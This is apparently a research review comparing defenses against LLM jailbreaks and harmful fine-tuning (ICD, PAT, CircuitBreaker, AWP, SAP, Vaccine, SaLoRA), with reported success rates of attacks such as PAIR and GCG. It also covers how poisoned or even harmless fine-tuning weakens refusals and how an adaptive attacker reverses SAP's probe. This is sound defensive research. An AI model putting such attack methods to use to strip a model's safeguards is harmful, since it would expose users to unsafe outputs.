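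The measured effect of ICD on GPT-4's MT-bench score also varies. The ICD paper reports a rise from 8.89 to 9.24 with two examples, while the PAT paper, which shares three authors with it, reports a fall from 9.32 to 6.67. The setups differed even without ICD, since the two undefended scores are 0.43 apart, more than the gain in the ICD paper. The ICD paper used the 0613 version of GPT-4, but the PAT paper does not name a version. The PAT paper's appendix lists one ICD example each for Vicuna and Llama 2, but none for GPT-4.

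Both papers print the same refusal example, and in both, one example changes Vicuna's score by only about 0.1 points. The disagreement is therefore about GPT-4, for which the PAT paper gives less detail. In that paper, other defenses also reduced GPT-4's score sharply, including a plain safety reminder, which lowered it to 6.28. This suggests that something in the setup contributed to the drop, although PAT itself lowered the score by only 0.55 points. The published details are not enough to resolve the disagreement, and neither result is a safe estimate of how much ICD lowers scores in general.

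JailbreakBench is meant to provide a common test. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes its public leaderboard, its archive of the jailbreak prompts behind each result, and its use of a single judge model. Its results also show why a defense needs to be tested against several attacks. On Llama 2, three of its four initial attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, but the fourth succeeded 90% of the time. The stored prompts make results easier to reproduce, but testing a defense with prompts written for an unprotected model is not an adaptive test.

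### Independent tests of prompt defenses

Zhou and colleagues' comparisons included a few-shot defense that appears to be ICD, tested against attacks that used no knowledge of the defense. It reduced PAIR's success rate from 82% to 27% on Vicuna and from 50% to 10% on GPT-4. It was weaker against handwritten jailbreaks, reducing their success rate from 79% to 41% on Vicuna and from 58% to 50% on Qwen.

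*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ICD on six small open models, using plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. The share of requests accepted fell on three models, for example from 31.5% to 26% on Phi. It rose on the other three, most clearly on Mistral, from 28% to 35%, but only by about half a percentage point on Qwen. Adding a refusal example therefore does not reliably make a model refuse more harmful requests, even when no jailbreak is used.

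Zhang and colleagues also measured side effects. On harmless questions that contain alarming words, full refusals rose from 6.8% to 11.7% on DeepSeek but fell from 8.0% to 6.4% on Qwen. The ICD paper had said its method avoided other defenses' problem of rejecting harmless prompts. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by less than two points on each of three models. Most other changes were small, but Llama's accuracy on health questions dropped from 53% to 36%.

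Xu and colleagues list PAT in their survey but did not test it. The most similar defense they tested is Self-Reminder, a fixed safety instruction in the system prompt. Averaged over their 13 attacks, it prevented 91% of otherwise successful jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B, but only 31% on Mistral-7B. They suggest that it helps Mistral less because Mistral's safety training is weaker. PAT's optimized prefix may depend less on the model, since it worked well on Vicuna, which also has weak safety training, but that result comes from PAT's developers, who tested it with a hidden prefix.

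### Training the weights

Xu and colleagues also tested CircuitBreaker, which fine-tunes the model's weights. It prevented 71% of otherwise successful jailbreaks on Mistral and 77% on Llama, so its protection varied much less between the two models than Self-Reminder's. It added no tokens to the prompt and slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks. Its main drawback is that developers have to fine-tune each model separately beforehand. The fine-tuning doesn't use a simulated attacker, so it is not adversarial training.

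Other researchers have adversarially trained language models, although the group considered this impractical. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of GCG strings and updated them a few steps at a time during training, which avoided a full search for each new attack. Their model resisted GCG well but was less robust to PAIR and TAP. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux and colleagues reduced the computation much further by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into. Small gradient steps work on embeddings as they do on pixels, and the training also made models more resistant to jailbreaks written in ordinary tokens.

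A hidden prefix cannot protect against attackers who can change a model's weights, because they control the whole system. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) addresses this threat with PATCHER, which trains a model against simulated attempts to fine-tune it for harmful use. PATCHER's protection weakened when the attacker had a larger dataset, but it also made the model more resistant to jailbreak prompts. The paper cites the group's work on AWP as a reason to expect that training against changes to the weights would help against changes to the input.

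## Weight perturbation, from image robustness to safe fine-tuning

AWP began as a remedy for overfitting. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), with Wang as corresponding author, reports that after 200 passes of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. In ordinary training on unaltered images, the corresponding gap is always below 10 points. Robustness on test images peaked around pass 103 and then fell while robustness on training images kept rising, which researchers call robust overfitting.

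### The weight loss landscape

The weight loss landscape describes how the loss changes as a network's weights move away from their trained values. To plot it, the authors moved the weights w a distance α along a random direction d and computed the loss on adversarial examples:

g(α) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_{w+αd}(xᵢ′), yᵢ) ]

The landscape is sharp if g rises steeply on either side of α = 0, and flat if it barely rises. New adversarial examples were generated for every value of α. Two earlier studies reused examples made for the original weights, which understated the loss, and did not find the expected link between sharpness and overfitting.

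With new examples, flatter landscapes were clearly linked to smaller gaps. The landscape stayed flat until test robustness peaked, then sharpened as the gap grew. Four improved versions of adversarial training, including MART, had flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than the standard version. But flatness alone did not guarantee the highest test robustness. Stopping training early gave the flattest landscape but fell short on test robustness because the network was only 60% robust even on its training images.

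### How AWP works

AWP flattens the landscape directly, by adding a second maximization to the formula for adversarial training:

min over w of max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_{w+v}(xᵢ′), yᵢ) ]

with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ for every layer l

Here v is a change to the weights, and w_l and v_l are the parts of w and v that belong to layer l. With γ = 0.005, the change to a layer can be at most 0.5% of the layer's size. The limit is relative because layers differ in scale. Also, in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged, so a fixed limit would allow different relative changes in networks that produce the same output.

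Each training step has four parts:

1. A 10-step PGD attack alters every image in the batch.
2. One gradient step changes the weights, within the limit, to raise the average loss over the whole batch.
3. The trainer computes the usual gradient at these perturbed weights and uses it to lower the loss.
4. The trainer subtracts v, so the network keeps the update but not the perturbation.

The attack in part 1 looks for the worst change to each image separately. All images share the same weights, so part 2 looks for a weight change that is bad for the whole batch. Part 2 adds only about 8% to training time, since the 10-step attack accounts for most of the computation.

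The direction of the weight changes matters. Random changes flattened the loss landscape about as much as AWP only at γ = 1, 200 times the size AWP used, and changes that large made the network hard to train. The paper's bound on the gap depends on the average rise in loss under random weight changes, and AWP lowers the bound by reducing the largest possible rise. Training against random changes targets that average more directly but barely helped, which limits what the paper's theory can explain.

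### What AWP improved

At the end of training, AWP raised ResNet-18's robustness from 44.44% to 54.73% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.82% to 30.28% on CIFAR-100. In AutoAttack tests of a larger network, AWP raised robustness from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, and from 51.10% to 54.23% with MART. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly with both methods.

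Most of the ten-point gain on CIFAR-10 comes from preventing the late decline. With each ResNet-18 taken at its best point in training, AWP's advantage was 2.6 points (55.39% against 52.79%). Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, likewise attribute AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. In their tests, small weight perturbations improved the best robustness somewhat, but large ones reduced it. They suggest that because a network has limited capacity, making it resist altered weights leaves it less resistant to altered images.

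Yu and colleagues also found that AWP did not need every image. Their variant chooses v using only adversarial images with a low loss, which a network memorizes most easily. ResNet-18's best robustness was 58.55% with the variant, compared with 55.54% with AWP. On a larger network, the variant beat AWP by 4.3 points under 20-step PGD but by only 0.8 points under C&W, another gradient attack, so the PGD results probably overstate the improvement.

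The AWP paper warns against "overoptimism about AI safety", a warning the ICD paper later echoed. The AWP paper measured robustness only under known threat models, and it notes that attacks on deployed systems can take many other forms.

### Perturbing only the weights

Other researchers introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in 2020 to improve accuracy on new data. SAM perturbs the weights in the direction that most increases the loss but trains on unaltered inputs. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) asked whether SAM also makes models robust. Wei was the corresponding author, and Wang was not an author. The paper describes AWP as a combination of SAM and adversarial training.

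The argument starts with a single layer that multiplies its input x by weights W. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, while changing the weights by δ adds δx. A network that tolerates one kind of change might therefore tolerate the other. The paper proves a version of this for a simplified two-class problem, where SAM makes the model rely more on robust features, which small changes cannot reverse. The effect is weak, with the relative weight on the robust feature rising by about 0.7% at a perturbation limit of 0.1.

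On CIFAR-100, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4% and accuracy on unaltered images from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training reached 52.4% under attack but only 58.3% on unaltered images. The 3.4% comes from a network trained with the Adam optimizer, while one trained with stochastic gradient descent, another standard optimizer, scored 11.4% without SAM, so the fairer gain is 14 points. The attack was also mild, since it could change each image only a quarter as much as the AWP paper allowed for attacks of this type.

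In a small test on text, the duality paper trains a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacks it by replacing words. SAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%, with no loss of accuracy. Because the model only chooses between two labels, these results provide little evidence about chatbot jailbreaks.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

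For language models, changes to the weights are themselves a safety problem. Developers often fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning three versions of Llama 3 on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. Attack success rates reached 60% to 86%, although two of the versions had started at 0%. The models' other recently acquired skills declined much less.

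The size of the effect depends on the data and the model. *GR-SAP* (2026), whose method is unrelated to SAP, reports that mathematics exercises can weaken safety too. But in *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found that harmless data did little damage on the three datasets they tried, while a small share of harmful examples did much more.

### Safety-Aware Probing

In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including joint first author Wei, looked for the cause in the gradients. While fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca, they compared the direction that improves task performance with the direction that makes the model less safe. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.3 in many layers, so following the task gradient also moved the model towards harmful answers.

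SAP measures safety with a contrastive loss, computed on harmful requests that each have a refusal and a harmful answer:

L_safe(W) = L(W, refusals) − L(W, harmful answers)

L is low when the model gives the listed answers a high probability, so L_safe is low when refusals are likely and harmful answers are not. A small step that raises L_safe gives a harmful weight change, ΔW = s · ∇L_safe, where s is the step size. SAP then uses a second quantity, which measures how much this change would hurt the task:

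L_su(W, V) = L_task(W + ΔW, V) − L_task(W, V)

V is the probe, a set of numbers added temporarily to the model's hidden states, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. By default, SAP adds it in layers 11 to 20. Each training step runs as follows:

1. SAP computes ΔW and sets V to zero.
2. In the inner update, one gradient step changes V to raise L_su.
3. In the outer update, SAP computes the task gradient with V in place and uses it to update the weights.

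SAP starts a new probe at every step, and the finished model contains none.

A first-order approximation shows why raising L_su should help. For a small ΔW, L_su is about s · ⟨∇L_task, ∇L_safe⟩. If this is positive, the two gradients point partly the same way, and a step that lowers the task loss also lowers the safety loss.

### SAP's results

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 on 2,000 Alpaca examples. They gave the models 1,000 harmful requests and used a moderation model to count unsafe answers. On average, 32.5% of answers were unsafe before fine-tuning, 37.4% after standard fine-tuning and 23.1% after fine-tuning with SAP. Task performance was about the same with and without SAP. SAP made the models safer than they were before fine-tuning, probably because it also draws on examples of refusals and harmful answers.

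SAP also helped when some of the training data was harmful. With a quarter of the examples poisoned, Llama 2's harmful score rose from 30.9% to 47.4% under standard fine-tuning but fell to 29.1% with SAP. With four other defenses, the score ended between 32.2% and 39.4%.

In the adaptive test, an attacker who knew about SAP fine-tuned the finished model further, reversing the sign of the probe update to steer towards harm. The harmful score rose from below 24% to only 27.6% after ten passes, while a model without SAP reached about 60% after five. This was probably not the strongest attack available to someone who has the weights. In a separate test, the attacker simply fine-tuned the model on harmful data, and SAP's advantage had shrunk to about 5% after 100 steps.

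SAP takes about 2.5 times as long per training step as standard fine-tuning (1.28 seconds against 0.50 on average), but uses almost no extra memory. AWP slowed training by a far smaller proportion because adversarial training was already slow. With equal total training time, SAP did better after 5 passes than the other defenses did after 15.

### How SAP differs from AWP

Wu and colleagues claim only "conceptual similarities" between SAP and perturbation methods such as AWP and SAM. All three compute a training gradient on a temporarily altered network and apply it to the original weights. AWP's alteration is adversarial. It raises the same loss that training lowers, and the network learns to withstand it. SAP's probe is instead chosen to help the defender, so there is no min-max problem. The closest thing in SAP to AWP's v is the harmful change ΔW, but SAP uses it only to choose the probe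 and never trains the model at W + ΔW.

Vaccine, from an unconnected group at Georgia Tech, is closer to AWP in form. It acts earlier, while a developer is first training a model to refuse. Huang and colleagues had observed that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden states on safety examples. At each training step, Vaccine therefore finds the change to these hidden states, within a fixed limit, that most increases the loss on those examples, and trains the model to refuse despite it.

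| Method | What it perturbs | Loss that sets the direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | Inputs and weights | The training loss | Resist altered images |
| SAM | Weights | The training loss | Improve accuracy on new data |
| Vaccine | Hidden states | The training loss, on refusals | Keep refusals through later fine-tuning |
| SAP | Hidden states | L_su, separate from the training loss | Steer the current update away from harm |

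Vaccine reduced harmful scores by up to 9.8% compared with standard safety training. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Panacea*, which shares an author with Vaccine, that this protection fades when models are fine-tuned for longer on data that is 10% harmful. After fine-tuning, Panacea instead adds a weight perturbation chosen to make harmful answers less likely.

### SaLoRA

Wang's own work on safe fine-tuning does not use perturbation. He is the last author of *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025), written with researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany. The method modifies LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W.

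Before training, SaLoRA runs about 300 harmful requests and their refusals through the model and finds the 32 main directions of each layer's output. It then changes the layer's LoRA update from B·A to C·B·A, where C = I − UUᵀ and the columns of U are these safety directions. Multiplying by C removes any part of the update's output that lies along them. C stays fixed during training, and SaLoRA uses no attacker or search for a worst case. The paper cites AWP only as background.

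After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-chat-7B rose from 0% to 23.7% with LoRA and to 3.5% with SaLoRA. Mistral's share started at 47.8%, then rose to 82.5% with LoRA and fell to 31.7% with SaLoRA. The test requests came from the same collection as those used to compute C, which may have favoured SaLoRA. Restricting the updates also made training harder. Without a special starting point for A and B, SaLoRA did worse than LoRA on common-sense questions.

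### Where the methods stand in 2026

In the April 2026 version of their paper, SAP's developers reported average harmful scores of 23.1% for SAP, 29.2% for Vaccine and 30.6% for SaLoRA. Li and colleagues had found that SaLoRA scored lower than Vaccine on Llama-2-chat-7B, at 3.5% against 20.2%. Both comparisons put Vaccine at a disadvantage because its designers meant it for initial safety training. Li and colleagues also gave it only about 300 examples.

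SaLoRA has had more outside testing. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) includes it among seven baseline defenses, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on a small Llama model with harmless data. The model refused 82% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 95% after LoRA and 99% after SaLoRA, so ordinary fine-tuning had not weakened safety in this test. When 5% of the data was harmful, attacks succeeded 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on Qwen with SaLoRA, compared with 94% to 96% with LoRA. SaLoRA therefore helps against accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate poisoning.

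In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) re-express a model's weights so that safety depends on fewer of them, then freeze those. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics, this reduced average jailbreak success from 20.8% to 6.9%, while mathematics accuracy fell only from 41.2% to 39.0%. Their main comparison omits SAP and SaLoRA but includes Lisa, which had the second-lowest average harmful score in SAP's comparison. Lisa cut mathematics accuracy to 14.4%. SAP's tests covered chat, common-sense and classification tasks, where such a loss might not appear.

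*HyperSafe* (2026) describes a way to repair a fine-tuned model while it is running. LoRA fine-tuning had raised average harmful rates from 1–5% to 19–31%, and HyperSafe brought them below 1% with almost no loss of task accuracy. SAP's models gave unsafe answers 32.5% of the time even before fine-tuning, so the results are too different to rank the two methods.
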